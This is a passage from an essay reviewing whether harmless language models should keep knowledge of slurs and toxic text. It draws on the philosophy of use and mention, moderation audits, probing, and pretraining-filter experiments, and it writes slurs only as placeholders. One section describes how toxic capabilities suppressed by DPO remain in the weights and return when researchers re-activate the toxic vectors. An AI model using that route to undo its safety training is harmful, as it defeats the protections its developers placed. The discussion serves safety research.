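# Why harmless language models may need to retain knowledge of slurs and harms

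## Slurs, toxic text and what it means for a model to know them

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, some of it abusive. Developers who want a harmless model, one that does not insult or demean people, commonly remove the abusive text before training. Some researchers object that a model also needs to recognise abuse written by others, and that a model trained on very little of it is worse at this. The dispute is over how much knowledge of abuse a harmless model should keep, and at what risk.

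A moderator on a social platform might ask a model whether posts containing a slur are abuse, quotations or complaints about abuse. One post reads "He called me a [slur] in front of the whole class and the teacher laughed." Another reads "You are just a [slur] to me", and a third quotes the word from a court record. A filter that searches for the word treats all three alike, so it deletes the pupil's complaint along with the insult. A model trained on text without the word could probably infer from "called me a" that it is an insult, but not whom it insults or how badly.

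Existing systems do poorly at distinguishing derogatory uses of a slur from reclaimed ones, in which members of the targeted group use the word to express pride or solidarity. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, and compared their classifications with those of human annotators. Agreement was between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

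The labels used to score the models are not very reliable, though. They come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators disagreed with one another even though they all belonged to the targeted groups. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The models also did worst on the slur against Black people and best on the one against women, so part of their low score probably reflects the annotators' disagreement.

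### The terms

A slur is a word that conventionally insults people for belonging to a group, so the insult does not depend on what the speaker feels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a speaker who insults a group by calling it a slur even while professing love for it. Many philosophers add that a slur has a neutral counterpart, a word for the same people without the insult. Lauren Ashwell denies this for gendered slurs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*, but the argument about language models does not depend on who is right. Reclaimed use is an exception to the rule that using a slur insults, and direct quotation usually is too, though philosophers dispute how completely quotation marks remove the offence.

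Toxic text is a wider and vaguer category that covers rude, hateful or abusive text, with or without slurs. Many experiments borrow their definition from Perspective API, a scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, quote that definition as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". In practice, "toxic" means whatever the tool scores above some threshold, often 0.5. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more vicious. A reported drop in toxicity is therefore primarily a drop in the tool's scores, which can differ from human judgments. Welbl and colleagues found that after they had strongly detoxified a model, human raters often disagreed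 with the high scores that remained.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe Perspective API as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. According to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model on the scale that much of the older literature uses.

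Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and so to continue whatever it contains, including abuse. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good replies, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. A popular form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point.

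The last term is the linear probe, which researchers use to test what a model's internals encode. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A researcher collects the activations $x$ for many texts that people have already labelled, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out high for the toxic texts and low for the others. Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays as it was. If so simple a classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations must already have carried the distinction in an easily readable form. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, fitted probes to four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and all four passed 91% accuracy on comments held back from the fitting.

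It is less clear what such a probe responds to. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces most of the confidence of a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to a few features in the earliest layers that respond to particular words. A probe like that could classify ordinary comments very accurately and still score the pupil's complaint as toxic.

### Four things that "knowing a slur" can mean

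A model may represent a slur internally, in that its activations differ systematically when the word, or abuse in general, is present. It may be able to detect abuse, which means giving the right label when asked. It may also be able to explain whom the word insults, why it does so, and why a particular post is or isn't an insult. And it may be disposed to produce the slur, in reply to ordinary requests or under provocation. People tend to confuse these four things, and the argument depends on keeping them separate.

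The best-documented gap is between representing toxic text and producing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. A probe for toxicity reached 94% accuracy, and they located vectors in the weights that make toxic words more likely when active. After they applied DPO, the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights, including the toxic vectors, had barely changed (the cosine similarity between old and new was above 0.99 throughout). The model had learned to avoid activating the vectors, and Lee and colleagues concluded that its earlier capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

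Yang and colleagues later corrected the explanation of how DPO reduces toxic output. Reducing the activity of the toxic neurons accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model, and the rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. But the weights again hardly changed, and the distinction between representing toxic text and producing it still holds.

A model can also register a slur without detecting abuse. WildGuard, one of the moderation models in Chance and Chang's audit, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and nearly every derogatory one too. Something in it presumably reacts to the word, but the reaction does not separate an insult from a greeting between friends. (The comparison is a little unfair to WildGuard, whose makers designed it for requests to chatbots and not for free-standing posts.)

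A model can detect toxic text without explaining its decision, and explanations that use the right concepts can accompany less accurate labels. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, returns a probability that a text breaks a policy but gives no reasons. When Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt, the models' written reasons used the vocabulary of the definitions whichever label they supported, but the labels from two models, Llama 3 and WildChat, became less accurate.

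A speaker can produce a slur without understanding it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the case of a non-native speaker who doesn't know the word is a slur. A model that copies an unfamiliar slur from its prompt is in much the same position.

Philosophers of language asked whether someone can fully understand a slur without being disposed to use it before anyone asked this about software. Inferentialists hold that the meaning of a word lies in the inferences it licenses. On Michael Dummett's version, knowing the meaning of an old slur for Germans involves inferring that someone is cruel because he is German. Timothy Williamson objected that people who are not bigots understand the slur without drawing that inference. He wrote that we find racist abuse "offensive because we understand it, not because we fail to do so". Some inferentialists reply that understanding a word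 requires grasping the network of inferences, but not being ready to make them. On both Williamson's view and this reply, a competent speaker can know what a slur does and never be inclined to say it. Whether a given way of training produces a model like that is an empirical question.

### Three ways to intervene

Data filtering removes selected text before the model learns from it, usually by scoring each document and discarding those that score above a threshold. The model never learns what only the discarded text could have taught it.

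Unlearning changes a finished model's weights so that the model loses particular knowledge or abilities. It succeeds only if the knowledge stays gone when someone tries to recover it.

Post-training that suppresses output teaches the model to prefer harmless replies. The GPT-2 experiment illustrates that this training can leave the underlying representation nearly intact.

### The argument

With those distinctions in place, the argument for keeping the knowledge runs as follows.

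1. People ask a harmless model to detect, discuss and counter toxic text.
2. These tasks require telling toxic text from similar text that is harmless.
3. Telling them apart requires representing toxic text.
4. Filtering or unlearning damages that representation.
5. So removing the knowledge has a cost in harmlessness itself.

The first premise is partly an empirical claim about what people use models for, which is hard to deny. Chance and Chang describe platforms turning to language models for moderation as Perspective API closes. The premise also includes the value judgement that doing these tasks well is part of being harmless. Someone who thinks harmlessness means only never producing abuse will reject this premise, and so the conclusion, whatever the experiments show.

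Premise 2 is largely conceptual, because detecting abuse consists in drawing this distinction. *HateCheck*, a test suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that differ only slightly, such as reclaimed uses of a slur, or a reply that quotes a hateful statement in order to condemn it. A system that reacts only to the shared words must get one side of each pair wrong. The premise doesn't require every case to have an agreed answer, so the low agreement among annotators in the reclaimed-slur study doesn't undermine it.

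The weak reading of Premise 3 is a conceptual claim that any system whose answers track a distinction must carry information about it. A word list meets that condition but fails on the pupil's complaint. The argument therefore depends on a stronger, empirical reading, in which the model represents what the writer is doing with the word. High probe accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model has such a representation.

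The knowledge may not have to be in the model's weights, because a user could put a definition in the prompt. The evidence for this is mixed: in one experiment, adding definitions brought several models closer to human judgement but moved two further away. ShieldGemma improved because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. But the definitions explained reclamation in general, so the experiment did not test whether giving a model the meaning of a slur it had never seen would help.

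The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is wholly empirical. Two studies of models with about a billion parameters directly support it for filtering. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that detection improved as they added toxic text to the training data. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, found that the model with the least exposure to toxic text had the weakest toxicity probes. Unlearning is a different operation and needs its own evidence. The argument also requires the damage to last, but later training may repair some of what filtering took away, since Wang and colleagues saw probe scores rise in all their models after instruction tuning.

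The conclusion is modest. It asserts a cost, and a developer can accept that the cost is real and still judge it worth paying.

### The case for removal

The main reason to remove knowledge of slurs and toxic text from a model, despite the drawbacks, is security, because nobody can extract knowledge the model does not contain. Suppression leaves the ability in place for others to recover. Lee and colleagues showed this when they switched the toxic vectors in their retrained GPT-2 back on and the model produced abusive text again.

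Filtering toxic documents out of the training data reduces abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and sampled 25 continuations for each toxic prompt. The chance that at least one scored as toxic was 0.87. It dropped to 0.41 after they discarded every document with a toxicity score above 0.05. This is a large reduction, but it left only 22% of the original documents, and the filtered model could still be abusive. A model can still build insults from ordinary words.

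Removing toxic text from training data may reduce bias as well as insults. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that, in small models, removing the toxic 3.39% of training sentences significantly reduced measured bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not lower bias as much, so the drop in bias seems to have come from removing toxic sentences in particular.

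A separate system can handle detection. When Welbl and colleagues used a classifier to screen their unfiltered model's continuations, the figure fell from 0.87 to 0.31. With the strictly filtered model and the same classifier, it fell to 0.08. On this view, some system has to know what toxic text is, but it need not be the model that does the writing. Chance and Chang's audit gives little support to either side on that point, because the purpose-built moderation models were no more or less reliable than the general ones. Using a separate classifier also addresses only part of the first premise. A classifier that returns a label can screen a post, but it cannot explain the word in the post to a language learner or write an answer to the person who posted it.

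## Using a slur and mentioning one

The pupil who wrote "He called me a [slur]" was reporting a word somebody else had said, not insulting anyone. Philosophers call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it, and have found the difference hard to define.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference between using and mentioning a word with the name "Jim". A speaker uses the name to talk about a man in "Jim went to Paris", and mentions it to talk about the word itself in "'Jim' has three letters". In 1940, W. V. Quine described one theory of how mentioning works, in which a word and its quotation marks together form a single new name, and the letters inside "count for no more than serifs or syllables". On this theory, the name "Cicero" matters no more to the statement "'Cicero' has six letters" than the verb "let" matters to the word "letters".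 Scholars disagree about whether Quine held the theory or only described it. If it were true, a slur in quotation marks would be as inert as one that appears by chance inside a longer word.

The distinction can be difficult to apply because people often use and mention a word at the same time. Suppose a newspaper writes that a landlord refused to let rooms to "[slur]s". The quotation marks attribute the word to the landlord, but the word also identifies the people he turned away. A reader who doesn't know the slur can't tell from the sentence who they were.

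Another difficulty is that mention doesn't need quotation marks. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that irony is a kind of mention. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing a forecast, or a hope, to mock it. Paul Saka (1998) held that the marks are optional even in writing, so that "Cats is a noun" is grammatical and true. He distinguished use from mention by the speaker's intentions and treated quotation as a matter of grammar (quoted in Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever 2023, *Notes to Quotation*).

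Saka later turned this into definitions of use and mention, which *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) applies to slurs. Saying a word brings many things to the hearer's mind, including its sound, its grammatical category, its meaning and the things it applies to. A speaker uses the word if he intends to refer to the things it applies to, and mentions it if he intends to refer to anything else associated with it. He can do both at once, which explains the landlord example. Some philosophers reply that mention always involves quotation marks, which are present in the sentence's underlying structure even when they aren't written. This hardly matters to someone reading a social media post, who has to supply the missing marks on either view.

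Researchers who label text need a more workable definition. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, take theirs from Shomir Wilson (2010). A token is one occurrence of a word, and Wilson counts a token as a mention if it refers to "a property of the token", such as its spelling, its meaning or the fact that a particular person said it. To apply this definition, an annotator still has to decide what the writer meant by the word. The words themselves are of limited help. Gligorić and colleagues matched 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies opposing them, and found that the longest run of words a statement shared with its reply averaged 3.44 words. The language models they tested often misclassified the replies as uses.

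### One slur in six sentences

A slur for people from a particular region might be spelled the same as an old word for a garden tool. Here "[slur]" always stands for that string of letters.

1. "Get off this bus, you [slur]." This is an attack, and the phrasing gives that much away to anyone. It doesn't reveal that the word insults people for where they come from. A reader who lacks that fact will take the sentence for ordinary rudeness.
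2. "The driver told police the man had called her a [slur] before he hit her." In this news report, the reader has to see that the word is the man's, and not the driver's or the journalist's. The grammar is enough for that. Knowing the slur adds that the assault may have been a hate crime.
3. "what does [slur] mean, someone wrote it on my locker." The writer is asking about the word, without quotation marks. Recognising the question takes no knowledge of the slur at all, but answering it does.
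4. "[slur]s don't want to work? Half the nurses on my mother's ward came from there." This rebuttal echoes somebody else's claim in order to reject it. The reader must know whom the slur insults, because otherwise "there" has nothing to refer to and the nurses have no bearing on the claim.
5. "Happy birthday to the loudest [slur] in the choir, from all your fellow [slur]s." To recognise this as reclaimed use, the reader must know that the writers and the singer belong to the group. "Fellow" is a hint, though an outsider could write it too.
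6. "Dad left the [slur] out in the rain and now the blade has rusted." The reader needs to know that the spelling belongs to two words, and that only one of them has a blade. Nobody has used or mentioned the slur here.

Some of these sentences support the case for keeping the knowledge better than others. A model with no knowledge of the word could probably classify the report and the question from their grammar. Recognizing the rebuttal does require that knowledge, because it is a rebuttal only if the slur and "from there" refer to the same group. Even perfect knowledge of the word may not be enough to classify the birthday message, because the answer depends on facts about the people involved that the text may not contain.

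### Harmless uses and harmful mentions

The birthday message uses the slur under Saka's definition, because its writers intend "[slur]" to refer to the singer and to themselves. A moderation rule that allowed mentions and removed uses would delete the message.

Philosophers disagree about why a reclaimed use of a slur is harmless. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, treats reclamation as a protest. A speaker who applies the slur to herself and her friends makes them all its targets. Taken literally, this would be self-hatred or a bad joke, so hearers look for another explanation and find a political one. Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore object that accounts based on meaning don't explain why outsiders can hardly ever use the word this way. Hom replies that bigotry is so common that when an outsider says the word, the hostile interpretation comes to mind much more readily. He also thinks outsiders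 can use reclaimed words more easily than people suppose. Gay people deliberately opened "gay" to everyone, and he has heard that some Latino speakers use a reclaimed slur among African Americans without giving offence. If this is right, a reader needs to know about the speaker and the community as well as the word.

A mention can also do harm. Hom uses the term "linguistic ventriloquism" for cases where a speaker utters a slur in a form he can defend, such as a quotation or a song lyric, while intending its offensive content to reach the audience. Someone who keeps asking a colleague about the history of the slur for her group is technically only mentioning it, but she has good reason to feel insulted.

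Ignoring the distinction can also do harm. A Wisconsin school district with a zero-tolerance policy fired a Black security guard for telling a student not to call him a slur, according to *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*. So the distinction is useful evidence about whether a sentence is harmful, but it doesn't settle the question by itself.

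### Whether quoting a slur is innocent

Most theories of slurs treat the insult as part of the word's meaning. Hom (2008), for example, argues that calling someone a slur roughly means stating that they deserve a negative moral evaluation for belonging to the targeted group. Quoting a word normally mentions it without applying its meaning. The sentence "'Italian' has seven letters" makes no claim about any Italian, and likewise, quoting a slur should derogate nobody.

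Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore disputed this view in "Slurring Words" (2013). They pointed out that quoted slurs still cause offence. If quotation makes a word's meaning inert, that offence can't come from the meaning. They proposed that slurs are taboo words, and that uttering them offends because it breaks the taboo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "deflationism" for views that deny that slurs have any special derogatory content.

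The proposal explains why a slur can still offend when it is quoted, but it is less able to explain why quoting a slur usually makes it less offensive. A strict taboo would forbid printing the word in a dictionary as much as shouting it from a car window, yet almost everyone finds the dictionary entry less offensive.

Lepore no longer holds the taboo theory. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) reject it, along with every theory based on meaning. They argue that whatever content a theory assigns to a slur, a speaker can use the slur and consistently deny that content. Their example uses a made-up slur from the Harry Potter novels for wizards with non-magical parents: "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" The sentence is coherent but still offensive, and the slur still offends when the speaker says that Hermione is *not* one.

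Their most striking evidence comes from words that only resemble slurs. A doughnut company in Australia apologised after an outcry over an advertisement that replaced two letters of "congratulations" with doughnuts, so that part of the word matched a racial slur. People were also outraged when an instructor teaching about filler words gave a Mandarin example that sounds like a slur, even though he had said beforehand which word it was and what it meant. Nobody in these cases used or mentioned a slur. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the sting attaches to certain sounds and spellings, which they call articulations. The abstract of *Inflammatory Language* adds that these trigger negative associations. The advertisement is also a difficulty for Quine's comparison, because the letters inside a longer word did matter.

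Hom answers that the articulation account faces a dilemma. Some racists use "Monday" as a code for the N-word, though the two words sound nothing alike, so sound can't be the whole explanation. If the account is based instead on the role the articulation plays in people's lives, it no longer covers the Mandarin word, which plays almost none of the slur's role. He explains quoted slurs through ventriloquism. In a society with so much bigotry, hearers can seldom rule out that the speaker is enjoying the word. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, argues that sounds offend because hearers recognise them as a particular word. This has trouble explaining both "Monday" and the reaction of an audience that knew the instructor was saying a different word.

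I find it hard to pick a single best view, partly because "offence" covers two things. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* distinguishes affective offence, the bodily and emotional shock of hearing the word, from moral offence, a justified response to wrongdoing.

Through repetition, people can come to feel a jolt when they hear a particular sound, which would explain what happened in the Mandarin class. When a witness repeats a defendant's words in court, everyone in the room may feel that jolt, but only the defendant has given them a reason to be morally offended.

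On this view, a slur's meaning stays active even in quotation, because hearing the word brings its meaning to mind. A speaker who only quotes the word doesn't apply it to anyone. If so, Stojnić and Lepore's look-alike cases mostly concern the jolt, and Stojnić and Lepore expressly decline to judge whether anyone in those cases did wrong. *Slurring Words* and its critics are, to a fair extent, explaining different reactions. Counting the reactions wouldn't show whether a speaker did wrong, particularly if slurring can be wrong apart from its effects, as *No Harm Still Foul* argues.

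### The quarrel over the classroom

Law professors have argued over the same question in practice. Kennedy and Volokh (2020), in *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond*, list teachers who faced controversy for quoting slurs from their materials. One had quoted the defendants' speech in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a leading free-speech case, and another had quoted the facts of a lawsuit over emotional distress.

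Their defence, *The New Taboo*, starts from how judges and lawyers behave. As Volokh summarises it on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the profession distinguishes improperly using a word as an insult from properly mentioning it as a fact in a case, and strongly prefers accurate quotation to a cleaned-up version. Law schools train people for that profession, so they should teach its norms. Kennedy (2021) similarly argues in *The Case for Quoting the N-word in University Classrooms* that a word that appears in key court decisions shouldn't be taboo where students read those decisions. But in another post, Volokh rules out using epithets to insult people, and he doesn't condemn teachers who prefer an expurgated form.

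The replies vary widely in quality. A columnist at Above the Law (2021), a legal news site, wrote that the article had incited him. Kennedy and Volokh answered in *We Reply to Anonymous Above The Law Columnist's Response* that the site had printed the word in full inside a quotation less than two years earlier. That was embarrassing for the site, but its inconsistency doesn't support saying the word in class.

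A better objection appeals to courtesy. Language Log's *Unmasking Slurs* quotes scholars who decline to spell slurs out because their community includes members of the targeted groups, who deserve consideration from everyone else. This objection works under any theory of quotation, as long as the word hurts some of the people present and a substitute would serve the same purpose. The Popehat Report adds that students who walked out of a school talk at which a speaker repeated an epithet were also exercising free expression.

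The two sides can accept each other's strongest points. Accurate quotation matters most when the exact word is evidence, as in a trial, and less when a lecturer only needs the class to know which word the case was about. A teacher can also do wrong through carelessness, without any malice. The 2024 paper on quotation describes a hypothetical teacher who repeats a slur many times to students whom the word has seriously harmed, without having tried to find out who they were. Hom, who defends quoting slurs in some lessons, likewise thinks that frequency and relish can turn a legitimate mention into ventriloquism.

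### What a rule about mention requires of a model

If a developer sides with the strictest critics and forbids a model to write any slur, even in quotation marks, the model still needs knowledge of slurs. To summarise the news report about the bus driver, it has to identify the slur and replace it with something like "a slur against people from that region", which requires knowledge of whom the word insults. It also has to leave mentions of the garden tool unchanged.

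A developer could enforce the ban more easily with a program that deletes every string on a list. The list would capture much of what matters if slurs were simply taboo words, as Anderson and Lepore once held. But the program would also delete the name of the garden tool, and it would miss newly coined slurs and "Monday" in its coded sense. Some person or system, perhaps a separate classifier, would still have to recognise slurs to compile the list and keep it current.

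Recognizing a slur doesn't require deep knowledge of it, however. Hom compares slurs with "water", a word that people used competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry. In his view, a speaker can be competent with a slur and know very little about the ideology behind it. A model that only had to mask slurs could manage with equally little knowledge. The strict rule by itself therefore gives a developer no reason to preserve richer knowledge, but questions like the one about the locker do.

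A permissive rule requires the model to make finer distinctions. If the model may quote slurs in a court summary, it must distinguish that request from one where a user wants the same word in a "quotation" to send to a neighbour. The wording could be identical, so the model would have to judge what the user intends to do with it.

The philosophers' own papers show how much a polite substitute relies on the reader's knowledge. Hom writes "the N-word" throughout. Stojnić and Lepore reject a blanket ban on quoting real slurs but keep to their fictional one. They invite readers to test each example against slurs they already know, which a reader who knew none couldn't do.

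## What toxic training text teaches a model about toxicity

A language model learns slurs, and learns to write them, from its training text. The most direct way to get a polite model would therefore be to train it on polite text.

### The case for cleaning the data

More abuse in the training text leads to more abuse in the output. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data score 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API, compared with 0.6% in C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. When Welbl and colleagues had models write without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for their own model trained on C4. Filtering the training text more strictly reduced toxicity further. After toxic prompts, the chance was 0.87 without the filters, 0.63 and 0.56 with two milder filters, and 0.41 with the strictest.

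In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, human raters also found the most strictly filtered model less toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of about 0.1, and the filtered model's between 0.02 and 0.04.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for cleaning the training corpus because post-training and output controls can't completely suppress the toxicity a model has already learned. Cleaning, they write, can "fundamentally reduce the toxicity that the model learns during training". Deleting a document also deletes whatever was useful in it, so they rewrite toxic passages instead. They instruct a language model to rephrase each toxic sentence. At each step, the system compares this model's predictions with those of a small second model trained on hate speech, and lowers the scores of the words the second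 model favours most. The more the two sets of predictions diverge, the more words it penalises and the more heavily. It produces several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and closeness to the original meaning.

Four existing models fine-tuned on the rewritten text all produced much less abuse. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best rival methods lowered it only to 0.42. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. The output also became less fluent and less varied.

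These results support cleaning pretraining data only indirectly. All four models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned from a clean corpus. Detoxify, the classifier that scored their output, had also helped select the rewritten sentences. None of the main measures tested whether the models could still recognise abuse.

One comparison by Shao and colleagues favours the other side of the dispute. Most of the improvement came from the second model, which had been trained on hate speech. The instruction to rephrase lowered GPT2-XL's figure only to 0.48 on its own, but to 0.26 when combined with that model.

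### What filtering does to detection

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering affected language-modelling loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Lower is better. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones. A rise of 0.9 means that the filtered model typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. General weakness doesn't fully explain this rise, because an unfiltered model about a third the size had roughly the same overall loss as the filtered model, but its loss on toxic documents was only 0.29 higher than the full-sized unfiltered model's.

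A higher loss on abusive text means that the model gives such text a lower probability. That is the goal for anyone who wants a model never to write abuse, but it could also mean that the model knows less about abuse. A linear classifier on the model's activations is a better test of what the model can recognise. After the strictest filtering, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts it catches, fell from 0.78 to 0.73, a drop that Welbl and colleagues call modest.

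Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested detection much more thoroughly. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, legal texts and code. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest scores and so increased the share of toxic text.

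They then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples and scored it on four detection tests. Social Bias Frames tests whether a model can spot offensive posts. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without any rude words. The other two tests are rounds 3 and 4 of DynaHate, a set of sentences written to fool a classifier. In the table, higher detection scores are better. The last column measures toxic output after toxic prompts, so lower is better.

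| Training data | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 71.3 |
| C4, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| C4, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.0 |
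| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.9 |
| The Pile, threshold 0.3 | 60.1% | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 78.5 |

Filtering reduced both toxic output and detection, but not equally. On C4, a threshold of 0.5 lowered detection by 1.8% on average and toxic output by 35% (averaged over three measures). Many developers would accept that trade. The strictest threshold lowered them by 5.2% and 52%, and most of the damage to detection was on DynaHate, where the round 4 score fell by 8.6 points. (The thresholds don't carry over between studies. A cut at 0.5 removed a quarter of the text here, although only 0.6% of documents scored that high in the C4 that Welbl and colleagues describe. That version had already lost every document with a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, and Longpre and colleagues had put those documents back.)

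Small differences in the table may mean nothing. Longpre and colleagues report a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, in which the Social Bias Frames score is 93.1 instead of 91.2. That 1.9-point difference is almost as large as the gain the inverse filter appears to bring on this test. The averages over all four tests are more trustworthy because they differ by only about 0.1 between the two sets.

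The same paper's experiments with quality filters suggest that reading less text does not by itself explain why a filtered model detects less toxicity. These filters scored documents by how much they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and discarded the ones that resembled them least. The strictest filter removed more than half of C4, yet detection rose by 1.8% on average. (One caption in the paper reports a fall, but the numbers and the main text show a rise.) Toxic output also rose, by 9.6%.

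Part of the reason may be that well-written text often contains rude language. In both collections, documents with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores than the rest, and the books in the Pile were well written and unusually profane. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, which made up about 7% of the data, average detection fell by 1.3% and toxic output fell by 6.2%. A novel usually shows who says an insult, to whom, and how the other person takes it, which may teach a model more than the insult alone would. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents increased toxic output by 9.7%.

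The loss of detection is more striking because every model in the table had been fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task before the test. The heavily filtered models still did worse, so the fine-tuning didn't repair all of the damage. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should protect detection during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. That advice is only good if developers can reduce toxic output effectively after pretraining.

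### Why exposure might make abuse easier to suppress

Li and colleagues proposed that toxic text in pretraining makes the second step easier. Their reasoning starts with how models represent features. A feature is any property of text that a model represents, such as being in French or being rude, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations. A model has many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

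Li and colleagues measure how badly a feature suffers from this by its entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The value is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. The measure ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

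For example, three features in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 when their lines are as far apart as possible, with 60 degrees between them. If two of the lines move to within 20 degrees of each other, and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17 while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

Entanglement matters when someone edits the model. Suppose a researcher reduces toxicity by subtracting $\lambda v_{\text{tox}}$ from the activations. Any other feature $j$ then changes by $-\lambda \, (v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_j)$. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, feature $j$ moves 80% as far as toxicity does. If feature $j$ were informal speech, the edit would also make the model sound more formal.

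Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations to test whether rare features are more entangled. Its data came from three generators that each cycled through the same four symbols in a different way, which gave twelve features. Twelve directions can't all be orthogonal in four dimensions, and the highest entanglement must be at least $\sqrt{8/44} \approx 0.43$, by a theorem known as the Welch bound. The researchers made one generator rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The features of the two common generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare generator's features were more entangled when it was rarest, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as its share of the data grew.

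By analogy, a model trained on clean text would have a toxicity direction that lies close to the directions of unrelated, more common features. Adding toxic text to the training data would separate them. The analogy is suggestive at best, since the toy features have nothing to do with meaning and Li and colleagues computed entanglement only in the toy model. Entanglement can't be computed the same way for a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of its features.

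### OLMo-1B and 4chan

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. They raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice. An advantage over the filtering experiments is that they kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding toxic text did not reduce the amount of harmless text. However, this meant that the total training text grew with the proportion of 4chan, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion.

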